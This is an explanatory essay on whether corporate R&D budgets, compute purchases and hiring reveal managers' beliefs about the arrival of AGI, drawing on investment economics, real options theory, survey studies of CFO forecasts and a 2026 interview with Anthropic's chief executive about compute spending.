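# What corporate R&D spending and hiring reveal about insiders' beliefs on the course of technology

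## How spending is used as evidence of belief

The managers of a company usually know more about its technology than outsiders do, and they publish only part of what they know. Forecasters therefore try to infer what managers expect from what the company buys and whom it hires. An oil company that pays for drilling rights in a new region presumably thinks there is oil there. Economists call this method revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. In recent years people have applied it to artificial intelligence to learn whether, and how soon, managers expect AGI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

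Spending on AI has been used to support two opposite conclusions. The first is based on how much the hyperscalers spend. These are the few companies that build data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and they are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into chips and buildings. The chips lose most of their value within a few years, so the purchases pay off only if AI soon earns enormous profits, which a moderately useful product would not. According to this argument, the companies' finance departments understood this when they approved the purchases, so they must expect something like AGI.

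Other writers see the companies' ordinary business activities as a sign of more modest expectations for AI. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released Sora, an app for making and watching short AI-generated videos. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, argued that a company still expecting its technology to run large parts of the economy would not bother to sell advertising alongside fake videos of historical figures wrestling. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) drew a similar conclusion from research budgets. AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He reasoned that this teaching is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that otherwise AGI is not close. Others ask why a company would hire a sales force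 for chatbots if it expected AGI within a few years.

Both arguments have ready answers. The news article *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told critics of the video app that the company mostly needs capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort goes to AGI. Managers who expected AGI in six years would still need revenue in the meantime, and might well sell videos to get it. They might also pay to teach models Excel if banks would buy the result next quarter. *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale* (Barrington and Farid, 2026) reports that OpenAI was shutting the app down by March 2026. The closure is consistent with Newport's picture of a failed attempt to make quick money, but equally consistent with OpenAI having found a better use for scarce computing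 power.

### From shoppers to firms

Revealed preference began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study shoppers from their purchases alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the approach to an attempt to base economics purely on behaviour. Its central consistency rule is that someone who chooses X when Y is available must not choose Y over X on another occasion when both are available. An economist who sees the same person shop at several sets of prices can use such rules to work out what she would buy at prices she has not yet faced. In Samuelson's theory, the shopper knows what she is getting, so her beliefs play no part.

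Economists later carried the method over to firms. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to test whether a firm's record is consistent with profit maximisation. Write the firm's choices in year t as a list y<sub>t</sub>, with outputs positive and inputs negative, and that year's prices as p<sub>t</sub>. The condition is

p<sub>t</sub> · y<sub>t</sub> ≥ p<sub>t</sub> · y<sub>s</sub> for every pair of years t and s.

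To pass this test, a firm's actual choices in each year must have earned at least as much, at that year's prices, as its choices from any other year would have. Real firms often fail such tests. Chambers and Echenique note that the theory is simpler for firms than for consumers, because an observer can measure output but not utility.

Research spending lacks that advantage because its output may arrive in ten years or never, and has no price today. Varian's test also recovers what a firm is able to produce, without using or estimating its managers' forecasts. People who infer beliefs from AI budgets use the name and general idea of revealed preference, but its theorems do not apply to their inferences.

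### Why actions count for more than talk

The reason to look at spending anyway is that insiders' statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Managers who need money have a reason to sound confident. *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) describes the general problem, in which an entrepreneur knows the quality of his project, lenders do not, and he can gain by exaggerating it. OpenAI is an example. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), it had no business model before its first popular products and told investors that AGI would bring profits. Altman told a laughing audience that he actually believed this, and he may have, but the claim was a useful sales pitch whether or not he did. Fortune (2025) likewise observed that predictions of AGI help to justify the sums going into hardware.

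Companies appear to disclose more when they are preparing to sell shares. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, found that firms sharply increased their disclosures in the six months before an offering, especially in the categories where they had most discretion. The firms that did so had larger price falls when they announced the sale, possibly because investors had concluded that some of the disclosure was hype. But these firms did not make forward-looking statements more often, which securities law discourages before an offering. The study therefore supports a general suspicion of what companies say near a fundraising more than it supports the specific charge that they inflate their forecasts.

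Leland and Pyle's own remedy was to watch what fraction of the project's shares, α, the entrepreneur keeps. Keeping a large stake ties up his wealth in one risky venture, which is worthwhile only if he expects the venture to do well. The market's estimate of the project therefore rises with α. In their worked example, a project in which the entrepreneur keeps nothing is worth exactly the capital that went into it. On this account, the signal is the stake rather than the size of the outlay, so a founder who spends a vast sum of other people's money tells them very little. Managers of a hyperscaler fall somewhere between that founder and one who stakes his own wealth, because they spend the company's own earnings, most of which belong to shareholders.

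In an online forum exchange about AGI forecasts, one participant argued that it is hard to raise large sums for something that obviously will not work, so the willingness of serious investors to fund AGI under heavy public scrutiny is a credible sign that it is at least a real possibility. An AI researcher replied, on anecdotal evidence, that the investors he had met did not understand the technology and would fund almost any presentable team. The first participant conceded that people commonly invest in things that will probably fail if success would pay enough. On that view, the funding is evidence that the chance of AGI is higher than one in a thousand, but it does little to show whether the chance is 10% or 50%.

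### The steps between a forecast and a budget

Getting from belief to spending takes several steps, and the inference has to travel back through all of them:

private forecast → expected payoff to this firm → marginal return of the input → constraints and incentives → observed spending

The private forecast is what managers expect of the technology, whether or not they say it in public. Even a confident forecast gives them no reason to spend unless their own firm stands to gain, and competitors may take most of the profit. Spending also depends on the marginal return, which is what one more unit of an input adds to the result. Managers certain of AGI by 2030 would still not hire a thousand more researchers if they thought the thousandth would add nothing, and they might put the money into compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models) instead. Constraints and incentives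 then affect the decision. Chips may be sold out, lenders may refuse to lend, or the chief executive's pay may depend on growth. Outsiders see only the spending and hiring that result.

Economists call this an identification problem, because one observed number depends on several unknowns. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share K dollars with a responder, who can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Each has one of two aims, to maximise his own money or to maximise the product of both players' payoffs (a strong form of fairness), and one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer.

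| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to K/2 | K/4 | K/2 |
| Rises from 0 to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to K/2 | K/2 | K/2 |
| Rises from 0 to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to K | K/2 | 2K/3 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, so someone who sees only the offer cannot tell a fair proposer from a selfish one who fears refusal.

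Managers with very different beliefs about a technology can approve the same budget. Suppose they commit $10 billion to a project and think it is worth exactly that. They may see a 50% chance of a $20 billion payoff, a 10% chance of $100 billion, or a 1% chance of $1 trillion. The expected payoff is $10 billion in each case, but only in the first do they give the project even a 50% chance of success. Other managers might spend the same amount while giving AGI no chance at all, because they have customers waiting to rent the machines.

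Manski concluded that choice data alone are insufficient and that economists should also ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. With both, economists can work out the rule that connects expectations to choices. AI forecasters have only the choices, so they have to assume the rule to infer the expectations.

### Whose belief, and whether it is right

Even if insiders' beliefs could be inferred from spending without error, the result would only show what insiders believe, though people often treat it as a finding about the technology. Economists make a similar leap when they assume "rational expectations", meaning that decision makers know the true probabilities. Manski thought this assumption was generally far too optimistic, because a person trying to learn those probabilities faces the same scarce data as the economist studying them. Managers at AI companies do see unreleased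 results, but they have no data from a world in which AGI has already arrived.

Insiders at the same company can also hold widely different views. Executives propose the large purchases, and boards approve them, relying heavily on what the executives show them. Researchers see the experimental results first but control little of the money. According to Fortune, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI. Meta was among the biggest builders of data centres at the time, so its spending did not reflect the view of its best-known scientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think institutions have no states of mind and merely behave in ways that an observer can interpret as choice. Whether or not they are right, a company's budget may not reflect a single belief, because it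 results from bargaining among people with different forecasts.

### What the accounts record

Outsiders see spending mainly through four kinds of figure, each with its own gaps.

R&D expense is the yearly cost of research and development, including researchers' pay and, at AI companies, much of the computing used for research. It combines spending on next month's product with spending on AGI. Because it includes pay in shares, a bidding war for staff can raise it without any increase in research.

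Capital expenditure, or capital spending, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A company can use the same chip to train a new model and to answer customers' queries on the same day, and its accounts seldom separate the two uses. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) may own few chips and rent the rest. The lab then records the rent as a running cost, while the chips' owner records their purchase as capital spending, so adding the two figures counts the same chips twice.

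A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for something, such as compute, in future years. Of the four, it extends furthest into the future, which makes it attractive as evidence of a forecast. But the headline total doesn't show what the buyer owes if it backs out or whether the deal depends on money it has yet to raise, and those are the terms that matter most here.

Headcount is the simplest figure and perhaps the easiest to misread. It leaves out contractors and counts a star researcher the same as a new sales recruit. It can also rise while the company's research group shrinks.

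### How much one observation is worth

Forecasters measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a neighbour orders twice his usual firewood. There is a 60% chance he would do this if he expected a hard winter, and a 20% chance if he did not, because wood might be cheap this month or he might have bought a bigger stove. The ratio is 60 to 20, or 3. Someone who had put the chance that he expects a hard winter at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, would multiply those odds by 3 and get even odds, or 50%.

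The double order should greatly change our estimate of what the neighbour believes, but it should change our estimate of the weather much less. Suppose one winter in four is hard, and the neighbour has modest forecasting skill, expecting a hard winter before 40% of hard winters and 20% of mild ones. He would then double his order before 36% of hard winters and 28% of mild ones. The ratio of these chances is about 1.3, compared with 3 for his belief, so the order raises the probability of a hard winter only from 25% to 30%.

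## From a forecast to an investment decision

To infer managers' forecasts from a company's budget, an outsider needs a theory of how managers turn forecasts into budgets. The standard theory in economics goes back to a 1967 article by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson on taxes and investment. In their model, a firm keeps adding capital until the last unit earns just enough in a year to cover the cost of holding it for that year, known as the user cost of capital.

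### The investment rule

The derivation in *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* starts from a market in which firms rent their machines. An investor can leave money in the bank at interest rate r, or buy a machine for P, rent it out for a year at c, and then sell it. The machine loses a fraction δ of its value through wear, and its resale price may also change by ΔP because new machines have become cheaper or dearer. If either choice paid better, investors would crowd into it until the advantage disappeared, so the two must pay the same:

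c − δP + ΔP = rP, which gives c = (r + δ)P − ΔP.

Here c is the user cost per machine. A firm that owns its machines bears this cost too, because it could have rented them to someone else. If k machines produce output worth f(k), the firm's profit is f(k) − ck, which is highest when the last machine adds exactly c to the value of output.

Managers in this model don't need to forecast demand, because they can always rent more machines tomorrow. AI companies have to order data centres a year or two before they can use them, so their managers must guess what the machines will earn by then. The rule is then to invest until the *expected* return on the last machine equals its user cost, and that expected return depends on the managers' private forecast.

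Suppose a server costs $100,000 and loses 20% of its value a year, and the company's investors require a return of 10%. The user cost is $30,000 a year. Managers think one more server would earn $80,000 a year if demand for AI surges and $10,000 if it does not, and they put the chance of a surge at p. The server's expected earnings are $10,000 + $70,000p, so it is worth buying if p is above about 29%. That threshold changes when other terms change, such as the server's price or the required return, even if the forecast does not.

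| Change from the starting case | Yearly user cost | Lowest p at which buying pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 29% |
| Investors accept a 6% return | $26,000 | 23% |
| The government refunds 10% of the price | $27,000 | 24% |
| Prices of new servers fall by 10% a year | $40,000 | 43% |
| A shortage raises the server's price to $150,000 | $45,000 | 50% |

A manager who puts the chance of a surge at 35% would buy the server in the first three cases and refuse it in the other two. An outsider who treated purchases as a measure of confidence would wrongly infer that the manager's forecast had changed. Falling server prices also involve a forecast about chips, separate from the forecast of demand for AI. Managers who expect much better chips next year have a reason to buy fewer this year, so optimism about one part of the technology can reduce spending on that part.

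Bronwyn Hall applied the same rule to research in *The Financing of Research and Development* (2002). Where firms can deduct research spending from taxable profit at once and receive no special credit, the tax terms cancel. The last dollar of research capital must then earn r + δ plus a marginal adjustment cost, the extra expense of changing the size of the research programme. Firms with the same forecast can differ in all three terms. Outside investors find research hard to judge, so a start-up that depends on them may need a higher return than an established firm that spends its own profits. For research, δ is the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete, which depends on how fast rivals innovate and imitate. An AI lab that expects competitors to match its next model within months has to earn back the model's cost in that time.

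Research spending can change without any news about technology, as it does when a tax credit lowers the cost of research. In the 1980s the United States gave firms a credit worth less than 5% of the cost of their research. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, estimated that manufacturers' research spending rose by roughly 1% for each 1% that the credit took off the cost.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

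The discussion so far assumes that the firm can sell or rent out its machines if demand disappoints. In practice, much spending is irreversible investment, which the firm cannot recover if its forecast proves wrong. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner could sell it only to another steel company, which would pay little if demand for steel had fallen. Computers have more uses, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Managers can often postpone a purchase they cannot undo, and they may learn something while they wait.

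Pindyck illustrated the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year. If it builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, for a net gain of $300, so a manager following the ordinary rule would build. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gains $850 half the time and nothing the other half, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is better because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell. Pindyck calculated that the firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642, so its expected value must be more than about 1.7 times its cost.

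The same figures show how much the option to wait weakens an inference about beliefs. Let q be the managers' probability that the price will rise. Building now gains 1,000q − 200 dollars on average, which is positive when q is above 20%. Waiting gains about 773q, so building now is better only when q is above 88%. An outsider who forgot that the firm could wait would conclude from the empty lot that its managers put the chance of a price rise below 20%, when they might put it at 80%.

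McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best time to invest when a project's costs and benefits both fluctuate, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea into a book-length theory of investment. Economists call this the real options approach, because a chance to invest resembles a financial option to buy a share at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value should be counted as one of the project's costs. Pindyck modeled how much capacity a firm should build and found that even moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its decision.

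According to McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, most firms make no explicit use of option methods. But he found that a cruder rule, rejecting any project whose expected return falls below some high minimum, can lead to nearly the same decisions. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines matched option theory in both size and timing, and were inconsistent with the rule of investing whenever expected value exceeds cost. Copper miners can study a long history of prices, but managers at AI companies have no comparable record of demand for AGI, so their caution may be less precise.

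Waiting is worth less when a competitor might take the market first, as in Pindyck's example of a market with room for only one firm. Managers who believe that the first company to build AGI will win most of the profit have little reason to delay, so their threshold for investing falls back towards the ordinary one. The ability to resell or rent out equipment also matters because it can limit losses. An AI company with too few customers could rent its chips to a rival if the rival still has enough demand. If demand for AI in general is late, rivals will have spare chips too, and the rent will be low.

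Uncertainty can also encourage spending, particularly on research. The widget maker learns next year's price whether or not it builds, but a drug company learns whether a drug works only by running trials. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, analyse this difference with an earlier model by Pindyck, who separated uncertainty that only work on the project can resolve from uncertainty about outside costs. In the simplest case, without discounting, a firm should start a research project worth V if it expects the cost to be below

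(1 + σ²/2)V,

where σ measures how unpredictable the cost is. At σ = 0.4 the firm should start a project worth $100 million even if it expects to spend up to $108 million, because it can stop if the early results are bad.

Managers may therefore approve a large research budget to find out whether a method works, without being confident that it will. Training a model on an unprecedented scale is partly an experiment of this kind, while building a data centre to serve customers is closer to building the widget factory. Since companies use the same chips for both, outsiders cannot easily tell whether uncertainty made a chip order larger or smaller.

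### The odds needed for a very large order

For an AI company the cost of buying too early may be bankruptcy. Suppose that a large order of compute gains G if demand arrives on time, with probability p, and loses B if demand is late. The expected gain is pG − (1 − p)B, so the company should place the order only if

p/(1 − p) > B/G.

A bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its money, so B may be many times G. If B/G is 9, the order makes sense only when p is above 90%. When a company declines the order, outsiders learn only that its managers put p below 90%, and their estimate could be 85% or 5%. They would learn much more from a company that placed the order, because its managers must put p above 90%, provided they had done this calculation.

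The ratio B/G also differs between companies. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses might stand to lose only half as much as it could gain, so the order would make sense at any p above one third. Its managers would order if they put p at 40%, while managers at a start-up facing a ratio of 9 would decline even if they put p at 80%. Anyone who judged confidence by spending would wrongly conclude that the hyperscaler's managers were the more confident.

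Here p is the probability that demand arrives on time, which is different from the probability of AGI. Demand arrives on time only if the technology works, customers adopt it quickly and this company earns enough from them before its bills fall due. If managers see an 80% chance that the technology will be ready and, if it is, a 60% chance that customers will follow soon enough, p is 48%. The company would then decline the order even if B were equal to G.

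In practice, managers can choose how much to order. They can reduce an order until a delay in demand would hurt the company without destroying it, so the amount they buy depends on both when they expect demand and how long a delay the company could survive.

### Why research budgets change slowly

A firm's research budget may take years to reflect a change in its managers' beliefs. Bronwyn Hall points out that half or more of R&D spending usually goes on the pay of highly educated scientists and engineers. Much of what they know exists only in their heads, so the firm loses it when they leave. Firms therefore try to avoid dismissing them in bad years and to keep research spending fairly steady. In 1986, Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman published some of the early evidence that firms set R&D spending as though changing it were very costly.

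Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, correlated several measures at American manufacturers in the 1990s with their own values two years earlier. The correlation was 0.69 for R&D rates, 0.27 for investment rates, 0.10 for employment growth and 0.08 for sales growth. He then simulated a firm that pays a cost for every scientist it hires or dismisses. The firm changes its research budget only when the budget is far enough from the desired level to justify that cost. Greater uncertainty makes the firm wait for a larger gap, because managers are more afraid of having to reverse the change. So research budgets may respond least to new beliefs in uncertain times, when outsiders most want to know what managers think.

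Bloom's result about uncertainty depends on what he assumes about adjustment costs. When he assumed that small changes cost almost nothing and only large ones were expensive, the effect nearly vanished, and he noted that there was very little evidence about the actual costs. Crouzet and Eberly offer another explanation for steady research spending, which doesn't require adjustment costs. They think research may stay up in recessions, when uncertainty is high, because firms want to learn whether projects will work. In quarterly American data since 1950, the ups and downs of private R&D have a correlation of 0.45 with those of the economy, compared with 0.73 for equipment and buildings.

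The typical speed of adjustment is easier to measure than its cause. Chen found in *Partial adjustment toward target R&D intensity* that firms usually close about half the gap between their past and desired R&D intensity in a year. Coldbeck and Ozkan (2018) found in *Comparison of adjustment speeds in target research and development and capital investment* that American firms reached their capital investment targets faster than their R&D targets.

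Suppose a firm spending $100 million on research decides, because of a new forecast, that it should spend $200 million. At Chen's typical speed, and with sales unchanged, it would spend $150 million after one year, $175 million after two and about $188 million after three. An outsider looking at the first year's increase could not tell whether the managers wanted 50% more research and had got it, wanted twice as much and were halfway there, or were still making up their minds. Schankerman and Nadiri (1984) therefore included both adjustment costs and how firms form expectations in a single model of R&D investment.

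This evidence comes mostly from firms whose main research expense is people. Frontier labs spend heavily on compute, and they can move chips from serving customers to research much faster than they can recruit scientists. But contracts signed a year or two earlier largely determine how many chips they have, so this year's compute bill may reflect what managers believed then.

### Why Anthropic did not buy more compute

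Most of these considerations came up in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview published in February 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to reconcile his forecast with his purchases. Amodei expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", which Anthropic describes as AI that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and use the same computer interfaces as people doing digital work. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%, and thought it about 50/50 that it would take only one to three years.

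Patel said that anyone who believed this forecast should want the biggest data centre they could get, because AI able to do everything a Nobel laureate does would have a market worth trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had been presenting Anthropic as more responsible about buying compute than its competitors. To Patel, that caution suggested that Amodei expected slower progress.

Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about how soon it would earn money. He thought trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after the country of geniuses existed, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. He gave medicine as an example. An AI might invent a cure quickly, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. The first Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

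He said Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, he had to decide in early 2026 how much compute to have in 2027. He could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, a $5 trillion commitment. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

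The $800 billion figure probably exaggerates the danger, because a company that had just multiplied its revenue by eight would have a good chance of borrowing the missing $200 billion. Amodei's other example, in which revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, is harder to dismiss. Revenue would then reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. Even such extraordinary growth would ruin a company that had ordered for a tenfold increase. Amodei said Anthropic had therefore bought enough to do well if demand was strong, but not enough to serve a full tenfold increase, and he accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

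Patel thought a real country of geniuses would be worth buying even if established companies were slow to use it, because the AIs could start their own companies or the lab could have them do AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve substantially more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if your competitor was buying $1 trillion. This was the argument that waiting loses its value in a race. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

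When Patel later asked why Anthropic planned to make a profit in 2028 instead of putting everything into research, Amodei gave a further reason for restraint. Returns on research compute are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of compute yields the same improvement. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and trains models on the other half. Raising the share for training from 50% to 70% would give the lab 1.4 times as much research compute for an extra $20 billion, but only about half the improvement of a doubling. Going from $50 billion to $500 billion would yield the same improvement as going from $5 billion to $50 billion. He thought the $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers.

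This is a claim about the marginal return on compute, and managers could believe it whatever date they expected for AGI. It is weaker than it looks, though, because a small improvement in a model could still be very valuable. A small lead over rivals might win a lab most of the customers, and Patel said that even with diminishing returns another genius could be worth a great deal.

In Amodei's explanation of profit, a lab chooses its compute before it knows how many customers it will have. If more arrive than it expected, they use chips intended for research and the lab makes a profit. If fewer arrive, it has plenty of compute for research but loses money. If he is right, a profitable lab may simply have underestimated demand, and its profit is not evidence that its managers have lost interest in building better models.

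Patel also argued that if the geniuses were one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei had already said that the world could not produce enough to fill an order that size starting in mid-2027. For 2029, he gave figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that every year, which would mean 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the industry would be spending $3–4.5 trillion a year by 2029, which he said was what his forecast implied. Patel objected that these were not Anthropic's figures, and suggested that Anthropic alone might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. Amodei said only that Patel's numbers for Anthropic were too small.

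Patel eventually said that Amodei's purchasing decisions made sense for someone who thought AI was about ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said that this was not his view and that he found it hard to imagine the industry failing to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses would arrive in 2028, when revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue would reach the trillions two years later.

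The purchases fit a ten-year view, as Patel said, but they fit Amodei's stated view just as well. Amodei gave the technology only about an even chance of arriving within three years, and revenue might lag behind it. His probability that Anthropic would earn $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 must therefore have been well below one half, so he would have refused the trillion-dollar order even if the possible gain had equaled the possible loss. Someone who expected the technology to take ten years would have refused it too. The refusal suggests that Amodei was not nearly certain of enormous revenue by 2027, but he had never claimed to be.

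Purchases for 2029 would distinguish the two views better, because Amodei expects revenue to reach a level by then that it would not reach until the mid-2030s under the ten-year view. But Anthropic did not have to order that compute until 2027 or 2028, given a lead time of one or two years. The industry's path to 300 gigawatts was an extrapolation, and Amodei did not control most of the companies involved. Anthropic's later commitments are better evidence on this point than anything it had bought by the time of the interview.

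Comparing companies' spending is a limited guide to how their forecasts differ. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan to put $50 billion into American data centres with one year's planned capital spending at Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). Those companies have other businesses to pay for a mistake, so they could spend more on a weaker forecast. Amodei suspected that some competitors, whom he did not name, had never worked out the risks in a spreadsheet and were buying because it sounded cool. If he was right, their orders are even weaker evidence of what they expect.

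In the interview, only Amodei's statement that he expects trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 distinguishes his view from the ten-year view. Outsiders began looking at spending to avoid relying on such statements from people who have to raise money. This one at least includes a date and an amount, so they can later check it against the industry's actual revenue.

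## Whether budgets follow managers' own forecasts

Amodei's interview was unusual because outsiders could compare a chief executive's forecast with what his company bought. Economists have made similar comparisons for thousands of firms by surveying managers about the coming year and then checking what the firms spent. These surveys supply the data on expectations that Manski thought economists needed in addition to data on choices. Most ask about earnings or sales over the next twelve months, and the studies that use them track capital spending or hiring rather than R&D.

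### Earnings forecasts and capital spending

Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, used a quarterly Duke University survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) at American companies. The CFOs report how much they expect their companies' earnings, capital spending and workforce to change over the next year. The economists first analyzed the average responses for each of 56 quarters. When expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, CFOs planned about 0.6 points more growth in capital spending, and actual US business investment then grew about 0.6 points faster. A model containing little besides these expectations accounted for 62% of the variation in plans and 38% of the variation in actual investment.

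For about 190 firms, the economists could match a CFO's forecasts with the firm's own accounts. When a CFO expected earnings to grow one percentage point faster, the firm's planned capital spending grew 0.4 points faster on average, and its actual spending 0.6 points faster. That average response was about as strong as in the economy as a whole, but expectations accounted for less than 10% of the variation in a firm's plans and about 4% of the variation in what it spent. A firm may build a factory one year and nothing the next, and such swings cancel out only when economists add many firms together.

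Gennaioli and colleagues think it unlikely that firms expect higher earnings because they have already decided to invest, since one year's investment adds little to a firm's capital and seldom pays off within the year. They also found more investment when CFOs were optimistic about the American economy, which one firm's plans could hardly affect. Stock analysts' forecasts predicted investment plans too, but only about half as strongly. This suggests that spending reflects managers' own beliefs, and not just a mood they share with the market.

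People who infer beliefs from AI budgets need to estimate forecasts from spending, the reverse of predicting spending from forecasts. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the slopes in the two directions multiply to give the share of variation explained. For individual firms, the slope from forecast to actual spending is 0.597 and the share explained is 0.043, so the slope from spending to forecast is 0.043/0.597, or about 0.072. If a firm's capital spending grows 50 percentage points faster than usual, the best guess is that its CFO expected earnings to grow only 3.6 points faster than usual.

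These results also give a rough likelihood ratio. A share of 0.043 implies a correlation of about 0.21. If forecasts and spending both follow bell curves, a firm whose investment growth is above its own average has a CFO with an above-average forecast about 57% of the time, which gives a ratio of 57 to 43, or about 1.3. For the economy as a whole, the ratio could be as high as 2.5.

The true ratio for a single firm is probably higher than 1.3, because survey answers record CFOs' beliefs imperfectly. An increase far outside a firm's normal range should also be stronger evidence than one that is merely above average. Still, the combined spending of many companies appears to be better evidence of their managers' average forecast than one company's spending is of its own managers' forecast. Combining companies' spending does not remove influences they share, such as cheap credit. When Gennaioli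 and colleagues accounted for recent stock-market returns, the response of economy-wide investment to expectations fell from 0.59 to 0.28. Accounting for changes in companies' borrowing costs had much the same effect.

### Uncertain forecasts and partial responses

Managers who expect the same growth may differ widely in how certain they are of it. Guiso and Parigi (1999), in *Investment and Demand Uncertainty*, used data in which Italian manufacturers gave probabilities for different levels of future demand. The less certain a manufacturer was, the less its investment responded to the demand it expected. The effect was stronger at firms that could not easily reverse an investment, as the real options approach predicts. It was also stronger at firms with substantial market power, which makes sense because they have less reason to fear that a rival will move first. Guiso and Parigi ruled out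 a shortage of cash at uncertain firms as the explanation for their results.

Bontempi (2007), in *Why Demand Uncertainty Curbs Investment*, followed Italian firms from 1996 to 2004 and concluded that the effect of demand uncertainty on investment may have weakened as the firms lost market power and could adjust their workforces more easily. In a panel of manufacturing firms, Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, found that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response of investment to a change in demand. An outsider who sees a small increase in investment therefore cannot tell whether managers raised their forecast slightly or raised it a lot but seriously doubted it.

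In one of the largest surveys of this kind, the Bank of Italy asks about 4,000 firms early each year to forecast their sales for that year. *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* (Ma, Ropele and colleagues, 2020) matched these forecasts with the firms' accounts for 2002 to 2017, giving about 37,000 yearly observations. When a firm's sales forecast was 10% higher, its capital stock was about 4% higher. In a simple model where firms can adjust their capital freely, the capital stock would also be 10% higher.

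Ma and colleagues explain the gap by the cost of changing the capital stock quickly and by errors in managers' reported forecasts. If adjustment costs were the whole explanation, an outsider using the simple model would underestimate managers' optimism. He would see 4% more capital and conclude that they expected 4% more sales, when they expected 10% more.

### Sales forecasts and hiring

In *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, Barrero (2019) studied hiring using a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Senior managers, most of them CFOs, give five possible outcomes for their firm's sales growth over the next year and a probability for each. Their answers are confidential, so they have little reason to exaggerate. Between 2014 and 2019, managers who expected faster sales growth planned to employ more people a year later, and on average their firms were already hiring more.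 Managers who were less certain about sales growth planned to hire less, but Barrero found no strong relation between uncertainty and current hiring.

Managers' forecasts of their firms' employment accounted for only about 15% of the variation in employment growth over the following year. Much of the hiring that outsiders observe must therefore come from events the managers did not foresee.

Expected profits appear to matter more for hiring than changes in the return that investors require. *Belief Distortions and Unemployment Fluctuations* (Lee, 2025) found that survey forecasts overreact to news, and that the resulting errors in expected cash flow drive hiring decisions. If this is right, a wave of hiring may be good evidence of what managers believed even though it predicts later events poorly.

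### How accurate the forecasts are

Managers in Barrero's survey forecast sales growth of 4.0% on average, and actual growth was 5.4%, so they were not too optimistic as a group. But they were far too confident in their individual forecasts, as CFOs were in a much longer study of stock-market predictions.

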